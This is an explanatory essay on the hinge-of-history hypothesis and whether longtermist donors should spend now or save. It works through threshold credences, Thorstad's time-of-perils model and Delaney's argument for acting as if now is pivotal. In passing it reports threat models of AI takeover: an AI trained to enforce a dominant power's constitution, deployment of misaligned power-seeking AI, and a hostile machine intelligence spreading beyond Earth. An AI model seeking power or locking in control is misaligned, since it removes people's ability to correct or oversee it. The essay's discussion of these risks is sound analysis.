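# Acting as if the present is pivotal when it probably is not

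## The hinge of history and the choice between spending and saving

People who give money or time to improve the very long-run future have to decide when to use it. Spending means funding or doing direct work now on a problem such as engineered pandemics. Saving means investing the money, or using it to recruit like-minded people, so that successors can spend it on whatever matters most in fifty or five hundred years. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, for example, has saved about $3.2 million. Its managers are waiting for an exceptional opportunity that may be years, decades or centuries away, and until then they grant less than 1% of the fund a year. Their 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

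Whether such patience makes sense depends partly on the hinge hypothesis, the claim that we are living at the hinge of history, the time when resources can do the most good. If the hypothesis is true, a donor who waits misses the best chance there will ever be, but if it is false, a donor who spends today uses up money that later people could have used better. Some people give the hypothesis only a low credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) and still think it should shape what they do.

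The choice between spending and saving matters most for longtermists. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism roughly as the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. Hilary Greaves and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defend a stronger version, on which effects on the far future matter most of all. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates its claim about the value of actions from its claim about what people should do. On its own, the strong version favours saving, because someone who cares about the next billion years loses very little by waiting two centuries, and invested money grows in the meantime. Only something unusual about the present could make spending now the better choice.

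The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he gave the idea its name: "We live during the hinge of history." He observed that science and technology were changing the world faster than ever, and thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. Parfit hardly argued for the claim that this period is so important. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) found an argument for it in a 2015 talk, which is that a single disaster could wipe out humanity until people have settled other planets.

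### What influence measures

MacAskill replaced Parfit's "important" with a quantity that a donor can act on. He defined the "influentialness" of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at that time. In 2019 he had counted one time as more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources that can only be spent on direct work to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second.

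This differs from the ordinary idea of a momentous time. Influence depends on what people could do, whether or not they did it. Someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career and could have talked him out of politics had a great deal of influence, even if they never tried. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to fix the whole human future, but who had no means of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time. Yet they had little influence, because they could not have turned resources into expected good. The present could likewise be full of turning points and still not be the hinge of history, if people today understand those turning points badly.

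"Expected good" is calculated using the probabilities of the person deciding now. Suppose a donor thinks they have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well and a successor would have an 80% chance. The donor should pass the unit on, even at a loss of up to 0.2 units of value.

The measure excludes investment. If savings reliably compound, people at an earlier time can always save their money for a later one, so a measure that included investment would automatically rank earlier times higher and be useless for deciding when to spend.

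MacAskill states the hypothesis as the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation with an astronomical number of people still to come. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, but MacAskill narrows the claim to people living now because, if the most influential time were a hundred years away, that would still be a reason to save. A donor may only need to compare the present with times that savings can reach, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is far more plausible but still thinks it unlikely, since most of what makes the present look special will also be true of the next few centuries.

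### Two pictures of a pivotal present

Two views of history would make the hypothesis true, or nearly so. One is the time of perils, the view that the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and engineered pathogens may soon provide another. On this view, within a few centuries people will either become wise enough to manage their technology or live on enough planets that no single disaster can reach them all. The philosopher Toby Ord, who defends the view at length, put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ord attributed almost two-thirds of the risk to misaligned AI.

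The value of reducing extinction risk now depends heavily on whether the risk falls later. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which at a risk of 20% per century is four centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains a tenth of one century's value, because the survivors face the same danger in every later century. If the risk is instead 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the same cut gains twenty centuries' worth, 200 times as much. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a fall, and concludes that without one, a high estimate of risk weakens the case for making extinction an overriding priority. MacAskill adds the condition that people now must also be able to do an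 unusual amount about the risk, since a danger that nobody can reduce is no reason to spend.

The other picture is value lock-in, the lasting control of the future by whichever values prevail at some moment. In most versions, that moment comes with advanced AI. In his chapter, MacAskill takes the idea from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of machine intelligence. In their account, a machine repeatedly improves its own intelligence, perhaps overtaking all of humanity within days or weeks. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine what happens to every resource within reach.

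More recent versions do not need so sudden a leap. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a dominant power that writes a constitution and trains an AI to understand and enforce it. The power builds its police and military machines to obey the constitution, keeps copies of the AI in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later systems' goals have not drifted. Such an arrangement could survive rulers' deaths, heirs who disagree with them, and rebellions, all of which have weakened past regimes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. Holden Karnofsky claims more broadly in *The Most Important Century* that there is a good chance that humans will cease to be the main force in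 world events this century, and that people now have the last opportunity to shape how that happens.

Lock-in has different stakes from the time of perils, because humanity may survive for billions of years and still have a far worse future than it could have had. Lock-in also comes in degrees. In work published by Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ in worth, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That would be an enormous amount for one century to settle, but it would leave about two-thirds of the variance for later people.

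### The dispute over how likely it is

MacAskill's base-rate argument starts from what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, which is to treat oneself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. This sets a prior, the probability one gives a claim before looking at the evidence. A Scot's prior chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland, for example, is 100 in 5.4 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people are still to come, and the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten takes evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of about 10 million. A factor of 100 conventionally counts as decisive, and a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides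 a factor of about three. The arguments for perils and lock-in are informal and concern events that have never happened. MacAskill also finds the conclusion "fishy". When a supposedly shuffled pack comes out in perfect order, a bad shuffle is a better explanation than luck. Likewise, when people conclude that they live at the most influential moment of all time, they are more likely to have reasoned badly than to be right. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, made this mistake when he told his ruler that theirs was the one moment in ten thousand ages.

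The inductive argument relies on a trend instead of a prior. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future knew of almost none of the threats to it and could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano. They probably also believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. Most longtermists would prefer that such a person had saved their money for later generations to use. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. The idea of nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Donors in 1970 did have some warning about intelligent machines, since Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had already seen possible dangers in them. Growth in moral and scientific knowledge has done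 the most to raise people's influence over time, and it should continue, so later generations will probably do more good with today's donors' money than those donors could now.

MacAskill thinks the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can hope to affect everyone, and the world economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth also means that people are working through the possible inventions quickly, which makes them more likely to come upon a decisive one. He takes this as evidence that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but it falls far short of showing that they are alive now. In 2019 he put the probability that this is the most influential century at roughly 0.1% to 1%, and admitted that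 the range felt made-up and unstable. He thought many longtermists he knew would have said more than 30%.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the base-rate argument attacks a claim that Parfit and Ord never made. MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes a vast future, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity was not about to die out and would have no reason to work against extinction. For Parfit, that danger is what makes this the hinge. The hypothesis can be repaired by saying that the *expected* number of future people is vast, which allows for an early end, but the prior is then no longer tiny. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. For any given N, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N. The prior is therefore the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, E(1/N), which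 is far larger than 1/E(N) when a short future and a vast one are both realistic. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Reaching a credence of one in ten would still take evidence that multiplied the odds by several thousand, which is demanding but no longer absurd. Much of the new prior does come from worlds that end early, where fewer people could be among the most influential, but those are also the worlds in which successful work against extinction would have made the most difference.

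Mogensen also objects to the inductive argument because the line between spending and saving is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, yet seems to treat a lasting change in a society's values as something direct spending can achieve. A rising return on direct spending also doesn't show that donors should wait, because the return on saving may have risen just as fast. Donors need to know the difference between the two returns today, which the comparison with 1600 does not provide.

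MacAskill has since moved away from his earlier view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, he said that close reasoning about particular trends had led to better predictions than the broad scepticism behind that view. His examples were COVID-19, solar power and AI. He now took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, and said the next decade might be special because investment in AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He added that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, did not share many of these views.

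People who reason carefully about the hinge hypothesis have put its probability anywhere from 0.1% to more than 30%. Donors cannot wait for them to agree, but may not need to. When MacAskill first set out his doubts in 2019, he thought it plausible that a credence of 30% and a credence of 0.1% would both justify putting significant resources into whatever would be best if the hypothesis were true. This reasoning is the hinge wager, the argument that so much more is at stake if now is the hinge that even a small chance of it can justify acting as though it were. He expected the credence to matter more for how donors divide their resources between reducing near-term risks and saving. But saving has large stakes of its own, so whether the wager justifies spending now at a credence of 0.1% depends on the threshold credence, the lowest credence in the hinge hypothesis at which spending now beats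 saving.

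## How a low credence can decide what to do

Suppose that spending now does A more good than saving if the present is the hinge of history, and that saving does B more good than spending if it is not. Let p be the donor's credence in the hinge hypothesis. Spending has an expected gain of pA and an expected loss of (1 − p)B, so it is the better choice when pA is greater than (1 − p)B. This is true whenever p is greater than the threshold credence, B/(A + B).

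Suppose that spending a donation now would do 100 units more good than saving it if the hypothesis is true, and that saving would do 2 units more good if it is false. Spending is then the better choice if the donor's credence in the hypothesis is above 2/102, or just under 2%. Two donors can therefore both think the hypothesis is very probably false and still have reason to act differently. A donor with a credence of 5% expects to gain 5 units and lose 1.9 by spending, so should spend. A donor with a credence of 1% expects to gain 1 unit and lose 1.98, so should save.

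The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to B, so it would still be just under 2% if both were a million times bigger. When the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. When A is ten times B it is about 9%, and when A is a thousand times B it is about 0.1%. The possibility that trillions of people may live in the future therefore strengthens the hinge wager only if it raises A by a larger factor than B. There is some reason to expect A to be larger, since a donor who spends too early can often start saving again but can't go back to a missed hinge. But B could also be very large, because savings can compound for centuries.

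A and B are both differences, which makes them easy to misjudge. A is what spending would achieve minus what saving the same money would achieve, in a world where now is the hinge. If a donation would do 100 units of good today and 70 in ten years, A is only 30, and with B at 2 the threshold rises to about 6%. A may not even be positive if the hypothesis is true. MacAskill leaves investment out of his measure of influence, so the present could be three times as influential as any later time and saving could still do more good, if the money grew fivefold before anyone spent it.

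B can also be negative. If the most influential time was in the past, the hinge hypothesis is false, but donors cannot send money back to that time, and influence may have been falling ever since. If it has, spending now would be right even though the hypothesis is false. A and B are best understood as averages over the many ways the hypothesis could be true or false.

### Two comparisons

A credence that is high enough for one purpose may be too low for another. Discussions of whether the present is pivotal often conflate two comparisons. The first is between working on long-run risks and helping people alive today, for instance by buying malaria nets. The second is between spending on those risks now and saving the money.

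MacAskill wrote in 2019 that a credence of 0.1% in living at a time of unusually high extinction or lock-in risk might be enough to favor work on those dangers over anything with only short-run benefits. He argued that, given the stakes, even a small chance could make that work better in expectation. Someone could therefore think the hinge hypothesis very unlikely and still be a longtermist. He added that even someone certain the hypothesis is false could be a longtermist, since a donor could save for a more influential time. Savings can also improve the very long-run future, so it is much harder to show that acting now is better than saving than to show that it is better than buying malaria nets.

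Made-up figures show how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose a donation to pandemic prevention would do 100,000 units of good if now is the hinge and none otherwise, while malaria nets would do 10 units either way. Saving the money would do no good if now is the hinge and 500 units otherwise, because later people would use it against dangers they understood better. At a credence of 0.1%, pandemic prevention is worth 100 units in expectation, ten times as much as the nets but a fifth as much as saving. It beats the nets at any credence above 0.01% but beats saving only above about 0.5%. A donor whose credence lies between those figures should prioritize long-run risks over malaria but save the money for now.

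### Where the expected value comes from

An unlikely hypothesis can supply most of an action's expected value. We can calculate how much with David Thorstad's model in *High risk, low reward*, in which every century is worth v. Suppose a donor can cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century then rises by fr. If the risk in every later century is s, surviving this one is worth v/s in expectation, counting this century's value. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/s, or fv × r/s.

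If the risk never falls, s equals r and the cut is worth fv, whether r is 20% or 2%. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century afterwards, r/s is 2,000 and the same cut is worth 2,000 times as much.

Suppose a donor gives this sharp fall in risk a credence of 1% and is otherwise sure that risk will stay at 20%. The unlikely hypothesis contributes 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 units of fv to the expected value of the cut, and the likely one contributes 0.99. About 95% of the expected value therefore comes from a hypothesis that the donor thinks is 99% likely to be false. The two hypotheses would contribute equally if the donor's credence in the sharp fall were about one in 2,000.

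The ratio of 2,000 assumes that the danger ends with this century. Thorstad's full formula allows it to last for N centuries, and the value of acting now drops quickly as N grows, because humanity may survive this century and still die out in the next. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first should try hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die regardless and would do better to enjoy the time they have. The table applies his formula with the same risks of 20% and 0.01%.

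| Centuries of high risk | Value of the cut, compared with constant risk | Share of expected value supplied by a 1% credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 times | 95% |
| 2 | 1,600 times | 94% |
| 5 | 820 times | 89% |
| 10 | 270 times | 73% |
| 20 | 30 times | 23% |
| 50 | about the same | 1% |

Parfit's few centuries of danger would still leave most of the value in the unlikely hypothesis. A peril of two thousand years would not.

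The result depends just as heavily on how low the risk eventually falls. At 0.1% a century instead of 0.01%, the ratio for a one-century peril is 200, and a 1% credence supplies about two-thirds of the expected value. But 0.01% could also be too high. A reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of the argument, objected that 0.01% a century is not really small. At that rate humanity would last about a million years on average, but the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. To last a billion years on average, humanity would need a risk of one in 10 million per century, and the ratio would then be 2 million.

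If later centuries are worth more than this one, the case in which risk falls accounts for even more of the expected value. Thorstad considers a version in which the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on. Under constant risk the cut is then worth fv/r, or five times fv at a risk of 20%. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, the cut is worth frv/s². The ratio between the two values is now 4 million, the square of the earlier ratio. Even at a credence of one in a million, the case in which risk falls would then account for about 80% of the expected value.

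These ratios compare the same action under two hypotheses, so none of them is A divided by B. The threshold credence depends on how spending compares with saving under each hypothesis, which the model can show with a few more assumptions. Suppose a donor who waits a century can afford to cut the risk at that time by ten times as large a fraction, and that humanity has an 80% chance of lasting that long. A proportional cut in the next century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low, so saving is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of fv under both hypotheses. Spending now is worth 2,000 units if the peril ends with this century and 1 unit if it never ends. A is therefore 1,992 and B is 7, which puts the threshold at about 0.35%.

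That figure falls within MacAskill's 2019 range for the hypothesis, 0.1% to 1%. By this calculation, a donor whose credence is 1% should spend and one whose credence is 0.1% should save. The calculation leaves out worlds in which the greatest danger is still to come, where saving would matter as much as spending does if the present is pivotal.

### How much credence the time of perils deserves

Thorstad does not use the model to recommend a wager, because he doubts that the risk will fall that far. People who think the risk is high now usually blame the destructive power of new technology. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. For the wager to work, something would have to reverse that trend and cut the risk several thousandfold. Thorstad examines three candidates in *High risk, low reward*.

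Toby Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will grow wiser by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone under one government would make the population that such a country's government cares about at most twenty times larger. Reducing the risk would therefore become at most twenty times as important to those in charge. Patience is limited too, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

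Another candidate is wealth. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people get richer they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils. He doubts it mainly because consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research also creates new technology, and a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth, for example, can also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety, which they have not done so far.

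The last is settling other planets, which would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 10,000, and the total risk at one in six. Engineered diseases could travel to Mars with people, and a hostile machine intelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably spread to other planets too. Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, and that pessimism about risk therefore counts against the claim that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

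The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell (2025) thinks that this last step does not follow. In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, he argues that expected value depends on every model a person takes seriously, weighted by its credibility, so calculating with only the most plausible model gives the wrong answer. A 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high whatever the other models imply, unless one of them has equally large stakes in the opposite direction. To show that the expected stakes are low, a person has to show that the high-stakes scenario is vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly replies that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if the chance that humanity ever brings the risk close to zero is itself close to zero.

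Yetter-Chappell suspects that the same mistake lies behind some disagreements among longtermists. He quotes Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, who have the impression that some longtermists think the best long-run projects do at most ten times as much good as the best near-term ones, while others put the figure at 10,000 or more. Some of those at the low end may be reporting what their favourite model implies instead of an average over all the models they find credible.

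Thorstad responded in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to assigning a hypothesis a probability of 1% without arguing for that number. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Many bold stories about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities.

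He adds that the time of perils hypothesis combines several bold claims. Its strong versions require that existential risk this century is 10% to 20%, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to give that combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵.

Thorstad also warns that each appeal to a small probability reduces the advantage that large stakes provide. A ratio of 2,000 falls to 20 if the donor has a 1% credence in the perils hypothesis. If the donor also has only a 1% credence in another claim the argument needs, such as a contested moral theory, the action is worth a fifth as much as the alternative.

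Yetter-Chappell replied that his 1% was an illustration for readers who find it reasonable. He considers the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. He also pointed out that *High risk, low reward* had called the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive but had not shown that its probability is negligible.

Yetter-Chappell is right about the arithmetic. A hypothesis that is very probably false can still supply nearly all of an action's expected value. Thorstad is right that the credence needs support, but it does not need much in the model with a one-century peril. There, the hypothesis supplies half the expected value at a credence of about one in 2,000, or one in 4 million if the value of each century grows steadily. At a credence of one in 100,000, it would supply only 2% of the value without growth, so the dispute over whether the right credence is closer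 to 1% or to one in 100,000 matters. The charge of fanaticism becomes serious when the credence is so small that the argument works only with growth.

Thorstad's paper does little to push the credence that low, because it doesn't assess the role of advanced AI. Many believers in the time of perils now rely on AI to end the danger, which they expect it to do, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that can manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a subject for one paper.

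*Charting the precipice* (2023), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines that version and lists 18 premises that the case may need. Some concern the present danger, for example that developers will deploy misaligned AI that seeks power. Others concern what happens if things go well. Aligned AI must be able to deal with the remaining risks and keep them low, the future must be long and good, and the correct moral theory must give that future overwhelming weight. Each premise could be false. Humanity might survive AI and meet another great danger later, or the suffering of farmed animals might make the future bad overall. If humans died out, aliens with similar values might settle the same region of space, so much less would be lost.

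Rethink Priorities assigns no probabilities to the premises, but considers it reasonable to give the whole case a low credence. A donor who relied on the case alone would have to be comfortable basing decisions on probabilities below 1%. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the chance that they are all true would be 15% if each had a probability of 90%, and about 0.6% if each had a probability of 75%. The real figure could be higher, since some premises may be unnecessary and several would tend to be true together. Even at 0.6%, the possibility that all the premises are true would supply more than 90% of the expected value in the model with a one-century peril.

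The case may not need a sudden fall in risk either. A reader commenting on Yetter-Chappell's essay objected that anyone who takes a vast future seriously must consider extinction in, say, the hundredth century absurdly unlikely, but withdrew the objection after working through the mathematics. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, it is still 1% in the hundredth century, yet the expected length of the future is infinite. This gradual decline is easier to believe than a 10,000-fold drop, though an infinite expected value brings its own difficulties.

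### Weighting a hypothesis without believing it

Drivers wear seat belts because a crash would be very bad, even though they don't expect one. Taking the precaution doesn't change their estimate of how likely a crash is. In the hinge wager, likewise, a donor who spends because of a 1% credence that the present is pivotal should still say that the hypothesis is 99% likely to be false, and should accept or refuse bets on that basis.

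Raising the credence because so much is at stake would count the stakes twice. The calculation already multiplies p by A. If a donor raises their credence from 1% to 10% because the consequences would be so important, the expected gain from spending goes up tenfold without any new evidence. MacAskill thinks people who want the world to do more about extinction may unconsciously overstate the risk, because they would be glad if everyone else thought it was high. Dangers close at hand are also easier to picture than those that future people will face. The wager removes one motive for exaggeration, since its supporters can admit that the hypothesis is unlikely without giving up their conclusion.

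Acting as though p were 1 means ignoring B altogether. This is a different mistake, and a donor can make it even with accurate beliefs. The donor with a credence of 1%, for whom A was 100 and B was 2, would spend even though saving comes out ahead in the calculation, and would keep spending however large B became. When Yetter-Chappell discussed an argument for acting as if the hinge hypothesis were true, he agreed with its general direction but declined to say that people should act that way in all respects. He thought uncertainty might justify setting some money aside to compound, because the stakes could also be high if the hinge comes later.

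Even when spending is clearly right, a donor who acts as though now is certainly the hinge may choose a different project from one who thinks it unlikely. Suppose one project would do 100 units of good if now is the hinge and 5 units of harm if it is not, perhaps because it uses up the trust of governments that later campaigners will need. Another would do 80 units of good if now is the hinge and 1 unit if it is not. The donor who acts as though certain would choose the first. At a credence of 10%, however, the first is worth 5.5 units in expectation and the second 8.9, so the second is better.

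A donor who treats the hypothesis as certain also has no reason to investigate it, but for a donor near the threshold, finding out whether it is true could be worth more than choosing well without knowing. With A at 100, B at 2 and a credence of 2%, spending beats saving by only 0.04 units in expectation. If the donor could learn for certain whether now is the hinge before deciding, they would spend if it is and save if it is not. In expectation, this would beat always spending by 1.96 units, almost 50 times as much as the donor gains by choosing spending over saving without the information.

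## What it costs to spend too early or wait too long

A donor might keep saving through the hinge of history, or might spend at an ordinary time after mistaking it for the hinge. In October 2025 Oscar Delaney argued that the first mistake is so much worse than the second that people should act as if the hinge hypothesis were true, even if they think it is probably false. Delaney works on grantmaking and research at Macroscopic, which funds work on AI safety and on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

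Delaney argues that if now is the hinge and people save, they could greatly raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, or of missing out on a flourishing future. They lose far less by spending now if the hinge is still to come, because they will have many years, perhaps millions, to save for it. Delaney concludes that it is prudent to act as if now is the hinge, even at a credence below 50%.

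Delaney holds that A, the gain from spending if now is the hinge, is larger than B, the gain from saving if it is not. If so, the threshold credence is below 50%. It falls to 1% only if A is 99 times B, so a donor with a low credence needs to know how large A and B are.

### Missing the hinge

Delaney thinks the first premise is obvious. If now is the hinge, later opportunities will be worse, possibly by orders of magnitude. By then, humanity might already be well on its way to a nearly ideal future, so savings could improve little, or it might have died out before anyone spent them.

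Even if the present is the most influential time in history, it could be only slightly more influential than the times that follow, and the growth of savings could then more than make up for the influence lost by waiting.

Waiting too long is catastrophic only if influence drops steeply after the hinge, as it would if humanity died out or a regime locked in its values and left nobody else a say. A donor therefore has to either lower A to allow for hinges followed by a smaller drop, or replace their credence in the hinge hypothesis with their smaller credence in a hinge followed by a steep drop. Even lock-in may leave much undecided. If MacAskill is right that about two-thirds of the variance in the future's value will remain after this century, people who save until then will still have a lot to influence.

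### Acting on a false alarm

Delaney calls the second premise less clear-cut, and how well it holds depends on when the real hinge comes. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, receives another $2 million a year, and can earn 5% on its investments. Its trustees spend everything and keep spending the $2 million a year for ten years. Then they realise they were wrong and begin to save.

If the real hinge is 30 years away, they will reach it with about $66 million, instead of the roughly $565 million they would have had by saving from the start. Delaney accepts that a case like this could be very bad, and includes political capital among the things people might use up too soon. Governments may be slow to act on a warning if they have already acted on one that was mistaken.

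This case deserves a lot of weight, since someone who suspects that AI makes now the hinge will often think that, if it isn't now, it is probably ten or thirty years away, when the technology is more advanced. Suppose saving would gain 50 units if the hinge is a few decades off and nothing if it is more distant. If a donor gives the nearer date a 20% chance, assuming that now is not the hinge, B is 10. With A at 100, the threshold credence is about 9%.

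Delaney expects the loss to be small if the hinge is 1,000 years away, because people will have time to notice their mistake and become patient, and because looking after resources for that long is difficult anyway. But if early and late savings earn the same return, a late starter never catches up, and after 1,000 years the trustees would still have only about 18% of what they could have had.

A better reason is that money is hard to keep for so long. Few institutions last 1,000 years with their aims intact, and no fund can outgrow the world economy for that long. Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed MacAskill's doubts with him in 2019, pointed out that a foundation with half the world's wealth would probably face new taxes. If something like that limits a fund's size, the trustees in the example will reach the limit only about 36 years later than if they had saved from the start, so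 their mistake will have cost them almost nothing by the time of the hinge.

A limit on how long savings last also makes it more likely that now is the right time to spend. In *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, Ben Snodin supposes that donors can pass resources on for only about 1,000 years and that one 20-year period in that time is the right time to spend. The prior chance that we are in that period now is one in 50. Snodin thinks this is low enough to justify scepticism about any argument that the time has come, but high enough that donors would probably want to spend something now based on the prior alone. With A at 100 and B at 2, a credence of one in 50 is just above the threshold.

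If the hinge is a million years away, today's savings almost certainly won't last until then. Extinction or lock-in may also settle the future for good before that. Shulman noted that this is almost certain if the chance of it happening is one in 1,000 each year. At that rate, the chance that the future is still open is 37% after 1,000 years and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. A hinge a million years away is a realistic prospect only if the yearly chance is tiny. In that case, the danger that alarmed today's donors was probably slight, and they will have wasted the money they spent on it. But they would have lost that money anyway if they had saved it.

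Spending too early can also help people survive until the real hinge. Gregory Lewis, who took part in the same 2019 discussion, imagined an extinction risk of 1% this century and 10% in the next. He thought donors should probably spend somewhat disproportionately on the first danger, because people must survive it to deal with the second. Cutting the first risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both centuries by 0.9 points, while cutting the second by one point raises it by 0.99. A donor who mistakes the smaller danger for the hinge therefore loses very little, provided a one-point cut costs about the same in either century.

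### Insurance at an unknown price

Delaney admits that the argument "feels a bit like cheating". It seems to let people act simply because the stakes would be higher if now were the hinge, without doing the hard work of finding out how history depends on particular choices. Delaney compares it to the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, in which a philosopher is very confident that the world contains a vast number of observers because such a world was more likely to include him. In Delaney's variant, the philosopher acts as though the world were large because his actions would then have larger effects.

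Delaney has no fully satisfying answer, but accepts the implication, arguing that people should weigh both the probability and the stakes, as they do when they buy insurance. But insurance is worth buying only at some prices. Paying $1,000 a year to insure a $300,000 house against fire is reasonable, but paying $100,000 a year is not, however terrible a fire would be. A donor who acts on the hinge hypothesis gives up the good that saving would have done, and so has to estimate how much good that is.

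Delaney also concedes that the argument has no numbers yet, and that a credence of 10% is very different from one of 1% or 0.1%. To get numbers, Delaney suggests assigning credences to different ways influence might change over time, and making assumptions about investment returns and value drift (the gradual loss of the aims for which people set resources aside). Researchers would then simulate many random futures for each rate of spending and judge the results under different ethical views and attitudes to risk. Delaney thinks the best starting point is Philip Trammell's model of patient philanthropy, which calculates when a donor should give.

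### A choice that comes round again

Delaney expects people who have spent too early to become patient later. But if each later generation also sees some sign that its own time is special, and reasons that missing the hinge would be worse than a false alarm, it too will spend what it has. One reader of Delaney's post objected that the returns from compounding would then be lost, and that nobody could run anything like the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

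Spending too early gives up a lot of compound growth. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of MacAskill's chapter gives the example of $1 that grows at 5% a year and becomes $17,000 in 200 years. Suppose that each generation has $10 million to give, that generations are 30 years apart, and that the fifth lives at the pivotal time. If the first four spend their money, the fifth has only its own $10 million. If they save it at 5%, the fifth has about $4.5 billion. Even at 2%, it has about $230 million.

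In a 2020 exchange with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, MacAskill argued that spenders have to defend a much stronger claim than savers do. His example is a small donor with 70 years left in which to give. If the quality of the best opportunities varies a lot, one year will be better than all the others, and the donor should save in the other 69. To justify spending this year, the donor has to show that it is among the best of the 70, whereas a donor who wants to save only has to show that saving this year will do more good than spending.

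Another participant asked what this donor will do when the best opportunity so far turns up in year 19. If the donor waits every year because better years are probably still to come, they will never give anything away. They could instead follow the solution to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then take the first who is better than all of those. Over 70 years, that means giving nothing for about 26 years, so the donor would let year 19 go by. There is a 37% chance that the best year falls in those 26 and the donor misses it.

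The same participant found it odd to believe that people cannot tell whether a promising opportunity today is a good one, yet expect them to judge correctly in the future. Lewis raised a related worry in 2019. He said that even people who lived at the hinge should not believe that they did, given such a low prior and such weak evidence. Saving for the hinge works only if later people get better at recognising it, and he saw reason to doubt that they would, because history may contain too few comparable cases for anyone to learn the signs.

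### Lewis's rule

Lewis concluded that if crucial moments occur but there is little evidence of them at the time, donors should save in ordinary times and spend heavily when there is some sign of one, even though the sign will fall well short of proof. Suppose the prior chance that any given decade is the hinge is one in a million, and today's evidence raises the chance for this decade to 1%. Lewis suggested that if donors don't expect their credence to be that high again for 1,000 years, perhaps they should drop everything and work on the current danger.

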